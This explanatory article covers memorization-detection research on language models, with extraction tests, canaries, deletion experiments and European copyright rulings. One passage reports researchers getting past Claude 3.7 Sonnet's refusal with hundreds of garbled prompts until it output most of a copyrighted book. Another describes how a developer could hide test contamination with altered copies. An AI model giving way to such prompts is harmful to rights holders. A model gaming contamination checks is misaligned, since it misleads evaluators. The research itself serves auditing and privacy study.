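# What memorization detection shows about finding out what a language model knows

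## Why memorized text is a useful test of our knowledge of a model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible next piece is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers by repeating that prediction many times. Companies train the models on enormous collections of books, web pages and other documents, and the models end up storing some of that text, which researchers call memorization. Given the right input, a model may write out a song lyric or most of a novel nearly word for word. Researchers have spent years on methods for finding out which texts a model has memorized, and how much of them. Courts and companies care about the answers because of copyright and privacy. Determining what a trained model contains is also a central difficulty in AI safety, and these methods give a rare chance to check how well anyone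 can do it.

### From training text to output

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into predictions. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. During training, the developer gives the model text, compares its predictions with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After repeating this over trillions of tokens, the developer stops changing the weights. Whatever the model retains from a particular page is stored in the same weights as its grammar, its arithmetic and what it retains from every other page, not as a separate document.

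The prompt is the text that someone gives to the trained model. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of software then picks one token, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. Because of random sampling, a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions even though its weights, and the probabilities they produce, have not changed.

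Multiplying the token probabilities gives the chance that the model produces one exact continuation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call this the generation probability. For a prompt *p* and a continuation *y* of ℓ tokens it is

$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability that a model will write a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, so it shrinks quickly. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will write the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about half a percent of the time, and at 0.5, roughly one time in a thousand trillion. Someone with the model's weights can calculate this probability without generating any text, by running the passage through the model and multiplying the probabilities of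 each actual next token. Outsiders who can only type into a company's chatbot often see only the text it returns.

A model's output also depends on how much training it has had. A base model has only learned to predict raw text, and if someone gives it the opening of a novel, it continues the text. Developers then usually train it further on example prompts paired with good answers, and on people's judgments of which of several answers is better. This later stage, called safety training here, teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain outputs. Companies may also add filters outside the model.

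A refusal is therefore weak evidence about what the weights contain. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial chatbots to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied only after the researchers had sent 258 garbled versions of the instruction, with scrambled word order and odd capitals. It then wrote out 95.8% of the book in nearly identical wording.

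### Three meanings of "contain"

The question "Does the model contain this text?" can be about membership, encoding or output. Membership is whether the text was in the training data. If it was, the text is a member, and otherwise it is a non-member. Encoding is whether the weights hold information about this particular text beyond what any good predictor of English would need, which is memorization in the strict sense. Output is whether anyone can get the model to write the text out. Researchers call it extraction when someone succeeds and the text was memorized.

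The answers can easily differ. The line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," which the hockey player Wayne Gretzky made famous, appears on so many web pages that it must have been in the training data of practically every large model. The weights very probably encode it, and a model given the first few words is likely to produce the rest.

A paragraph from a village newsletter that a web crawler picked up once is as much a member of the training data as the Gretzky line. It is much less clear whether the weights hold anything specific about it, since models memorize only a portion of their training text and researchers suspect that repetition is a main cause. If no prompt produces the paragraph, the model may have memorized none of it, or may have memorized it too weakly for the text ever to appear. Cooper and colleagues report memorization this weak in published books, where some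 passages have a generation probability of only about 10⁻²¹, which is still far above that of any comparable unseen prose. A person sending a thousand queries a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage once.

Finally, an existing model cannot have memorized a sentence that someone wrote yesterday, but any competent model will finish "Please find attached the minutes of last week's meeting" from the first half. A sufficiently elaborate prompt can also steer a model to much less predictable sentences. Cooper and colleagues tried an existing method in which a program searches for a strange, optimized prompt that makes the model output a chosen target. The method counts the target as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the target. It worked for the Gretzky line on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. It also worked for a remark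 of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after that model's training data ended. Because the method can succeed on text the model never saw, its success on the Gretzky line doesn't show whether the model had memorized it.

Even deciding whether a text was in the training data requires a rule for what counts as the same text, because the web is full of near-duplicates.

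### Two courts on whether weights hold a copy

Copyright judges have had to take a position on this, and in November 2025 two of Europe's courts took opposite ones.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), distinguishes membership, encoding and output more carefully than one might expect.

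Membership was easy to establish because nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. The judges mentioned statistical methods for cases where the training data are unknown, but they did not need them here. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, seems to overstate the point by describing the court as convinced even without knowledge of the specific training data.

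As evidence of output, GEMA's lawyers had asked questions such as what the text of a given song was, then requested the chorus or a verse. They used OpenAI's model 4 and custom assistants built on 4o, with no web search, so the words had to come from the model. The models returned altered but clearly recognizable lyrics. OpenAI replied that users can provoke such outputs, and demonstrated this with a riddle of thirteen small tasks whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges agreed that this was possible but found GEMA's short questions nothing like the riddle. They also ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex.

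OpenAI's remaining argument was that the weights reflect patterns learned from the whole of the training data and hold no stored songs. The court rejected this, holding that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to CMS, another law firm, it made no difference that the works existed only as probability values spread over many parameters (another word for weights), as long as the model could render them recognizably. Nobody had to point to a separate record of "Atemlos" in the network. The judges compared storage spread across parameters with an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound and is still a copy, and with a kind of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.

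LG München I also treated the prompts as evidence of the copy, not as a precondition for it. On this reasoning, a copy could exist even if reading it out required special knowledge and full access to the weights. So the court accepted that encoding is separate from output, and then inferred encoding from output. That inference looks sound for well-known songs that everyone agreed were in the training data, but it would help far less with an obscure text such as the village newsletter.

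In London, the High Court had just rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, the court held that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights contain learned patterns and features and do not contain or reproduce the copyrighted works. OpenAI had described models in much the same way in Munich, without success.

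It is hard to say how much of the conflict is about law and how much is about facts. One court considered a text model and pages of recognizable lyrics, while the other considered an image generator. The Munich judges remarked that legal scholars disagree about copies in models partly because they assume different facts. American courts have so far focused on output. Taylor Wessing reports that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not analyse the weights as copies and considered memorization only as a risk that the model would reproduce text. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs had not demonstrated substantial extraction in either of the two decided American cases.

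Both European rulings have gone to appeal. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, expected OpenAI's challenge to focus on whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction. The entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty has asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

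Meanwhile, the lower court in Munich has ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs, as The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reported on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the ruling again treats memorization as copying and directly contradicts the London ruling.

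### What makes text easier to look for than an ability

Memorized text is one of the most convenient targets for testing a detection method because the researcher knows the exact string in advance. A program can compare the model's output with that string token by token, or allow a small, stated number of changes, so no one has to judge whether the result is good enough.

For some models, the training data are public as well. OLMo 2 is one, so Cooper and colleagues could compare 5,000 Wikipedia passages known to be in its training data with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ends. The full list of Llama 3.1's training data is not available, but researchers know that the data included Books3, a large collection of books.

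This answer key covers whether a text was in the training data and whether the model outputs it. But nobody has a list of what the weights encode, so researchers must infer this even in the best case.

Hidden capabilities, which are things a model can do but does not do under ordinary testing, are much harder to work with than memorized text. One example is finding a certain kind of flaw in software. Many different outputs might count as success, so researchers can't just look for a single string, and someone has to decide which outputs qualify. No document lists the abilities that training produced, so with an ordinary model researchers usually have nothing to check their answer against. They can get around this by planting an ability themselves, as they do with password-locked models, which show the ability only when the prompt contains a set password.

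Any test of what a model contains can report something that isn't there (a false positive) or miss something that is (a false negative). For example, a tester might call an email written yesterday memorized because the model completed it, which is a false positive. Concluding from a refusal that the model never stored *Harry Potter* would be a false negative.

Researchers can measure false positives by running the same test on texts that cannot have been in the model's training data. When Cooper and colleagues did this with endings of only ten tokens, OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced 7.54% of the endings from its training data and 1.84% of those from other texts. The false positive rate was therefore about a quarter of the apparent memorization rate.

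False negatives are harder to count, because that would require a list of everything the weights encode, which we don't have. The test that Cooper and colleagues propose limits false positives to a rate chosen in advance but sets no limit on false negatives. This is a defensible choice for memorization research, where Cooper and colleagues say that researchers consider claiming too much the worse mistake. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability would probably consider a false negative worse.

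We therefore need to know how often the available methods make each kind of error when someone can check the answer. We also need to know how much confidence those error rates justify in conclusions about a model's abilities, which usually no one can check.

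## Establishing what the model was trained on

Even when a developer has published the training data, researchers must decide what counts as a match before they can evaluate a detection method. Suppose the only copy of a passage from the US Constitution in the training data is missing a comma. Under a rule that requires an exact match, the original passage was not in the training data, and a model that recites it perfectly seems to have produced text it never trained on.

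### Membership by shared n-grams

Most rules in use for deciding whether a text counts as a member of the training data compare short runs of tokens called n-grams, where n is the number of tokens. If each word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams: "the cat sat", "cat sat on", "sat on the" and "on the mat". *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the training data.

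The value of n sets how strict the rule is. If n is the length of the whole text, the text counts as a member only if the training data contains an exact copy. If n is 5, any five consecutive tokens are enough, so a passage could count as a member because it contains "at the end of the". Developers pick values in between when they check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared 50-character strings when checking GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared 8-grams when checking Llama 3.

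### Deleting what a model can recite, then retraining

Liu and colleagues tested these rules by removing text from the training data and checking whether the model could still produce it. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and kept the passage if greedy decoding returned the other 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages this way.

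Next they deleted those passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch on what remained, and ran the same test again. In the mildest version, they removed only exact 50-token copies. In the stricter versions they removed every 50-token window that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the passages. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model:

| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training tokens kept | Passages still completed |
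|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

Model size made little difference. The four models still completed 40% to 48% of their passages after exact deletion, and 1% to 2% after the strictest filter.

The table also shows why it is hard to pick a good n. Exact matching misses much of the text that is effectively a copy. The 5-token rule catches nearly all of it but also matches almost a third of the training data, most of which can hardly be a copy of anything the model had memorized.

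### What the surviving passages were

Many of the passages that survived exact deletion came from web pages built from a template. One family-history site has a page for each surname, with the same questions about the family's origin and coat of arms, and only the name changes. Study-guide citations, standard definitions of dyslexia and the internet of things, and part of the Sixth Amendment also survived. The remaining training data still contained a copy of the Sixth Amendment passage without the words "speedy and public" and another with different capitals and punctuation, and an exact search would have missed both.

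Liu and colleagues looked for such neighbours by scanning the training data for any window within 20 token edits of a surviving passage, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The search took so much computation that they ran it on only a few passages, but they found near-duplicates every time. The six passages they show come from the three milder filters. The remaining passages plausibly have near-duplicates too, since many are obviously templates, but the sample is small.

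The passages that survived the 5-token filter were mostly patterns, such as the ten times table, alphabetical indexes, and calendars. A model can continue these without having stored the particular page. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the same passages to the original GPT-2 XL and to a model they had trained on a separate portion of the web data. As the filter became stricter, these other models also completed a larger share of the remaining passages.

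A few survivors fit that description less well. One was a numbered list of US presidents with their terms of office. The model could not have worked out by counting that Thomas Jefferson came after John Adams, so it had presumably learned the order from pages that worded it differently. If so, it stored the facts without needing that particular text.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on a different model. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens after removing every exact copy of 1,000 passages that the original model could complete. The new model still completed 74.4% of them according to the main text, and "above 60%" according to the supplement. The paper does not explain the difference, but either figure is well above 40%. One likely reason is that many of the passages were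 software licences and other boilerplate, which exist online in many slightly different versions. The main effect therefore replicates, but its size seems to depend heavily on the kind of text deleted. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try the stricter filters, so only the original experiment supports the 1% figure.

### Learning a text from damaged copies

If a model can learn a text from near-duplicates, someone could make them on purpose. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about its quantum chip Willow. For each text they made 2,000 altered copies, none of which shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original. They then trained existing Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the copies.

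They damaged the copies in three main ways:

- **Cutting the text into chunks.** Each copy held short pieces of the text, with random tokens filling the gaps. This mostly failed when the pieces were 25 tokens long, and even with 100-token pieces only some models succeeded.
- **Replacing scattered tokens.** This worked extremely well. Even with about half the tokens replaced at random, the smallest model learned to complete the text word for word.
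- **Flipping capitals.** A person can easily read "THIS Is A stRing", but the software that splits text into tokens divides it quite differently from "This is a string", so a comparison of tokens finds little in common. This was also generally effective.

The second method works because each copy is missing different tokens, so together the copies contain the whole text, and the model learns to fill the gaps. Larger models generally did better, and some needed only a few training steps.

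Liu and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the definition compares the target with one training text at a time, not that it uses n-grams to measure similarity. Nobody could have made the damaged copies without the original, so preparing them put information about the original into the training data. A comparison with each text separately will miss this. A dishonest developer could use the same trick to train a model on the answers to a public test, and then truthfully report that the training data has no n-gram overlap with the test.

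### Are near-duplicates members?

Cooper and colleagues object to the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They argue that near-duplicates are in substance members of the training set, because a model trained on a near-copy has trained on the content, even if the punctuation differs. On this view, a model that completes the Sixth Amendment after exact copies were deleted from its training data has memorized it from the near-copies that remained, and Liu and colleagues misclassified the passage as a non-member.

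Cooper and colleagues therefore define membership with a tolerance. They choose a measure of distance, such as the number of token edits, and set a maximum. A passage is a member if the training data contain any sequence of the same length within that maximum distance. It is a non-member only if no such sequence exists, which is a stricter requirement than being absent from the training data.

A detector's grade depends heavily on whether near-duplicates of a passage count as training on it. Suppose a detector flags all 151,598 passages as memorized by the model that was retrained after exact copies were deleted. If only exact copies count, every flag is a false positive. If near-duplicates also count, a large share of the flags are correct.

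The share of completed passages fell from 40% to 8% once the deletion covered windows with 20 tokens in common. Roughly four fifths of the completions therefore depended on training text that overlapped heavily with a deleted passage, so I think Cooper and colleagues are right about most of them.

Liu and colleagues themselves call such survivors de facto members under a different definition. The two groups agree on the facts more than the criticism suggests, and mainly disagree about which definition to use when deciding what a completion proves.

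The tolerance, like n, still has to be chosen. Cooper and colleagues allow up to 5 edits in 50 tokens in their near-verbatim tests, while Liu and colleagues counted anything within 20 edits as a neighbour. A surname page that repeats the family's name several times could easily fall between the two limits. Choosing a tolerance also doesn't settle how to treat text like the ten times table, which a model can continue whether or not a near-copy was in its training data. For such text, Cooper and colleagues rely on their conformal test, which compares a passage's generation probability with those of similar passages that were not in the training data.

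The damaged copies are a harder case. When half the tokens are random, each copy is about 25 edits away from any 50-token stretch of the original, which is more than any sensible tolerance would allow. The article about Lyles would remain a non-member, even though the model had plainly learned it from its training data. This conflicts with the principle that a model can memorize only members. But producing the conflict takes a deliberately built dataset, and Liu and colleagues could not do so with natural text. For ordinary web data, the near-duplicate rule looks like the better way to label members.

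Checking whether a text was in the training data also takes a lot of work, because someone has to search billions or trillions of tokens for approximate matches. Choosing texts published after the training data ends does not remove the need to search, because new texts often repeat old ones. Cooper and colleagues used the 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as a text outside the training data to compare with *The Hunger Games*, and found that the newer novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They had to remove the quotations to make the comparison meaningful.

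### Planting a random number

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by writing text themselves and adding it to the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced a method for doing this in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They called the planted texts canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas.

In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters. They had drawn the nine digits at random, so no knowledge of English or finance could help the model predict them. After training, they computed how probable the model found that sentence and each of the other sentences with a different nine-digit number. The rank of the canary is its place in that list, with the most probable sentence first. From the rank they calculated its exposure:

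$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here |R| is the number of possible canaries, which is 10⁹. The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30, the highest possible value. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20.

Exposure measures how much the model helps someone guess the secret. Without the model, a guesser would need about half a billion attempts on average. With it, the guesser can try the numbers from most to least probable, and the number of attempts needed equals the secret's rank. Each extra point of exposure halves that number. A number the model had learned nothing about would typically land in the middle of the list, with an exposure of about 1.

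The method can detect memorization that ordinary use of the model would not reveal. After the words "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have chosen a wrong first digit and missed the canary. But the complete canary was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it in a single digit. The other numbers serve as controls because they have the same form as the canary and differ only in that nobody planted them.

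Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests sentence endings in emails. They planted canaries, which were sequences of random words, among more than a billion training sequences, repeating each canary between 1 and 10,000 times. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest canaries. Even at 10,000 copies, the exposure reached only 10, which made the canary about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative but still far too unlikely to extract.

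The formula is still in use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) to detect slight increases in a secret's probability when the model does not output the secret. The paper also cautions that exposure depends on the set of candidates, so a score of 20 means something different among a billion numbers than among a million.

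### Hubble: two versions of the same model

Random numbers are easy to check but look little like the books and personal records that people worry about. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to more natural text with a set of models released in October 2025. Each standard model has a perturbed twin with the same design and almost the same training data, but the researchers inserted extra texts into the twin's data. The core set has eight models, covering every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 and 500 billion tokens), and standard or perturbed data.

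The inserted texts include passages from popular and obscure books, Wikipedia articles about recent events, court cases, chat logs, questions from standard AI tests, and invented biographies that give a person's birthplace, university, email address and other details. For most kinds of text, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each example to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The examples that appeared 0 times are the controls. Because the assignment was random, they don't differ systematically from the others in topic, style or date.

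Before inserting anything, the researchers searched the original data for documents that matched the planned texts. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total, and dropped short texts that matched too many pages by accident. Otherwise a passage listed as appearing once might have appeared dozens of times. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set. The perturbed models performed no worse on general tests.

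The first main finding is that models memorize inserted texts less when they train on more data overall. Both perturbed 8-billion-parameter models saw the same inserted texts the same number of times, but the one trained on more data, 500 billion tokens, memorized them less on nearly every measure. A password that appears once in a small training set is therefore at more risk of being memorized than the same password in a large one. The experiment does not fully explain why, because the copies in the larger run are both a smaller share of the data and further apart, and either could matter.

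Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model showed no memorization of them. Checks during training showed that the model had memorized them at first, then lost them as it trained on other data. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread across the whole run. The researchers recommend placing sensitive text early, though a developer can do this only after recognizing the text as sensitive. They also describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization, so the model may retain traces of the early texts that the tests miss.

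Unlike dilution, greater model size increased memorization. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the smaller ones at the same number of copies, and their memorization became measurable with fewer copies.

The number of copies at which memorization appears also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages repeated 4 times than to the controls. When tested on whether it would write the passages out, it showed a difference only from 16 copies. Wei and colleagues also use the insertions to evaluate membership inference, where random assignment removes clues, such as dates, that could reveal whether a text was in the training data.

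Wei and colleagues trained models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies, which bears on the dispute over near-duplicates. The models could still supply personal details, and at high repetition the larger one, given only a name, was more accurate than the model trained on exact copies. But when the researchers added reworded questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to the training data, the model failed to answer the originals. So a model can learn a text's content from reworded versions, but a researcher cannot assume that it has.

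### What planting buys, and its price

Planting texts in the training data helps show whether repetition causes a model to memorize them. In ordinary web text, a sentence may be easy to reproduce because it appeared often or because it is simple, and sentences that appear often also tend to be simple. When chance decides how often each planted text appears, a large enough difference in how well the model reproduces each group must come from the repetition. The standard twin, a nearly identical model trained without the insertions, provides a second check.

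However, the experiments take a lot of computing time, about 200,000 GPU hours for Hubble. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduce this by running ten experiments in a single training run, including a repeat of the deletion experiment. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data and barely affected general performance. The model answered 55.15% of held-out test questions correctly, against 55.51% for the ordinary model. But one experiment could change the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for this and found no interactions, though their method was not suitable for the deletion experiment. Wei and colleagues made a similar check by training three models, each with only one category of inserted text, and got matching results.

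Planted text is also artificial, and how it is planted can affect the result. Bordt and Pawelczyk added different kinds of canary to the ends of conversations and found that rare tokens left a much clearer trace than random ones. A developer who tested only with random tokens would get a more reassuring result for the same model. In Hubble, the inserted passages stayed whole, while ordinary documents can be split between two training sequences. Apart from the set of rewordings, Hubble's copies were also identical, whereas real texts spread through quotations, excerpts and slightly altered reposts.

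Hubble's models differ from commercial ones most in scale. Hubble's biggest training set has 500 billion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3, and commercial models are also much larger than Hubble's 8 billion parameters. By Hubble's findings, the extra data should weaken memorization and the extra parameters should strengthen it, so the number of copies at which a Hubble model memorized a passage cannot be applied to a commercial chatbot. Testing the chatbot the same way would require its developer to plant the texts before training.

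## Getting a model to reproduce its training text

To test an existing model, researchers take a passage they know was in its training data and try to make the model write it out. Each more sensitive version of this test has turned up memorized text that earlier versions missed.

### Fifty tokens in, fifty tokens out

The standard test, called discoverable extraction, is a longer version of the one Liu and colleagues used in their deletion experiment. A researcher gives the model 50 tokens of a training text, and the passage counts as extracted if greedy decoding returns the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence. Because the prompt comes from the text itself, the test measures what someone who already has half the passage could extract.

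Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used this test to find out what makes a model memorize more. They studied GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Testing all of the Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one GPU, so they drew samples. They deliberately included many long and heavily repeated passages in their main sample, so its percentages show trends, not how much of the Pile the models had memorized.

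Extraction rose with model size, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and prompt length. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extracted passages by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies in the data, and the share they reproduced rose steadily as the number of copies multiplied. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

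Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could have explained the effect of size. To check, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. They estimated from a separate random sample that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that the largest GPT-2 model could not.

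These patterns are less consistent across different families of models. Meta trained its OPT models on data that overlapped with the Pile, after removing duplicates. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether removing duplicates or some other difference in the data was responsible.

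The result on prompt length matters most for detection. The model's weights were the same at 33% and 65%, so the shorter prompt failed to reveal much of what the model had memorized. The researchers call this the discoverability phenomenon, and concluded that auditors probably need to prompt a model with its own training data.

The standard test also misses some copying because it compares the output with only one continuation. Among passages with about 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. The test counted the outputs that the model had copied from a different place as failures.

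### Counting attempts

Greedy decoding produces a single output, which can miss a text that the model is quite likely to write. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, which belongs to another family of models trained on the Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The correct 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the output drifted away from the original. If it had picked the correct token, it would have reproduced the rest too. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model writes the whole continuation verbatim 16.2% of the time. A user would therefore see it about once in six attempts, even though the model fails to reproduce it in the standard test.

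Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the generation probability, here called *q*. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To see the text at least once with probability *p*, someone needs 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ to be at least *p*, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a certain passage on each attempt, and a tester wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or about 298.1, attempts, which rounds up to 299. With only 100 attempts, the tester would miss the passage 37% of the time. If the model's chance of writing the passage is 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 attempts.

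A researcher who has the model's weights can calculate *q* without making any of these attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with the formula.

They then measured how much the single greedy attempt misses, using 10,000 emails in the Pile from the energy company Enron. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' continuations, while sampling with no limit on attempts could reach 9.04%. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%, a larger gap in percentage points.

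The figures for unlimited attempts probably include some text that the models had not memorized, since a model given enough attempts will eventually write almost anything predictable. Comparing training text with unseen text at a fixed number of attempts is more informative. Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 unseen emails from a 2007 collection for testing spam filters. With 500,000 attempts and a required probability of 90%, Pythia 2.8B could produce 4.4% of the Enron continuations and 0.3% of the unseen ones. Emails from a spam collection are not an ideal comparison for Enron's office email, but the difference is almost fifteenfold. The greedy rate for the Enron continuations was 1.3%, less than a third of the rate with 500,000 attempts.

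Greedy decoding can also make extraction look easier than it is for ordinary users. Suppose the correct token is always the most likely one, with a probability of 0.8 at each step. Greedy decoding will reproduce all 50 tokens on the first attempt, but random sampling will do so only about once in 70,000 attempts. If an email counts as extracted only when sampling has at least a 50% chance of reproducing it within the allowed attempts, sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes more than 17 attempts per email to match the greedy extraction rate.

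The choice of test can reverse a comparison between two models. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced Enron emails at a higher rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B. When Hayes and colleagues used sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. A developer who relied on the standard greedy test would have wrongly judged GPT-Neo safer to release, at least if users can try more than once.

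### Counting close variants

Tests that require an exact match also miss some memorized text. If a model reproduces a paragraph of *The Great Gatsby* but adds one space after a dash, both tests described so far may count it as a failure. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) had already argued that looking for exact copies isn't enough to identify memorized data.

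The natural solution is to add up the probabilities of all continuations that are close enough to the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) accepts up to five token edits in a 50-token continuation. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's older model Llama 1 13B gives the exact text a probability of 14.3%. A slightly different version is more probable, at 14.8%, and another has a probability of 6.7%. These three alone add up to almost 36%.

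There are too many variants to run them all through a model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million ways to replace one token out of 50, and about 1.25 trillion ways to replace one or two. Insertions and deletions add more. Almost all of these variants, such as a sentence with "jazz" in place of "the", would not be worth testing anyway.

Sampling from the model avoids most of the nonsense but is slow. If the close variants have a combined probability of 1%, then by the attempts formula it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Measuring the combined probability reliably takes many more samples, about 100,000 for each passage if the probability is 0.1%.

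Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search, a method that follows several partial continuations at once:

1. Start from the prompt and consider the model's 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and drop the others.
3. Extend each of the 20 with its own 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, and keep all the candidates at the last step.
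5. Discard those that differ from the original by more than five edits, and add up the exact probabilities of the rest.

The total is a lower bound because it includes only real near-copies, with their correct probabilities, and the search may have dropped others. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A faster version also drops a partial continuation as soon as it has too many edits to qualify.

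Such a narrow search works because easily extractable text stays close to the model's top choices. For 50 tokens to have a joint probability of at least 0.1%, the typical token needs a probability of about 0.87. A token that isn't the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, and ten such tokens would bring the joint probability below 0.1%, so the text can depart from the first choice at most nine times. For one *Gatsby* passage, the search found 89.4% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

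They compared the methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2. For the two probabilistic methods, a passage counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Passages extracted |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, exact match | 0.61% |
| Probabilistic, exact match | 1.42% |
| Greedy decoding, up to 5 edits | 1.62% |
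| Probabilistic, up to 5 edits | 2.57% |

The most sensitive method found about four times as many passages as the standard test. The rates stayed near zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages that postdate the training data, so the increase doesn't seem to come from counting ordinary predictions as memorization.

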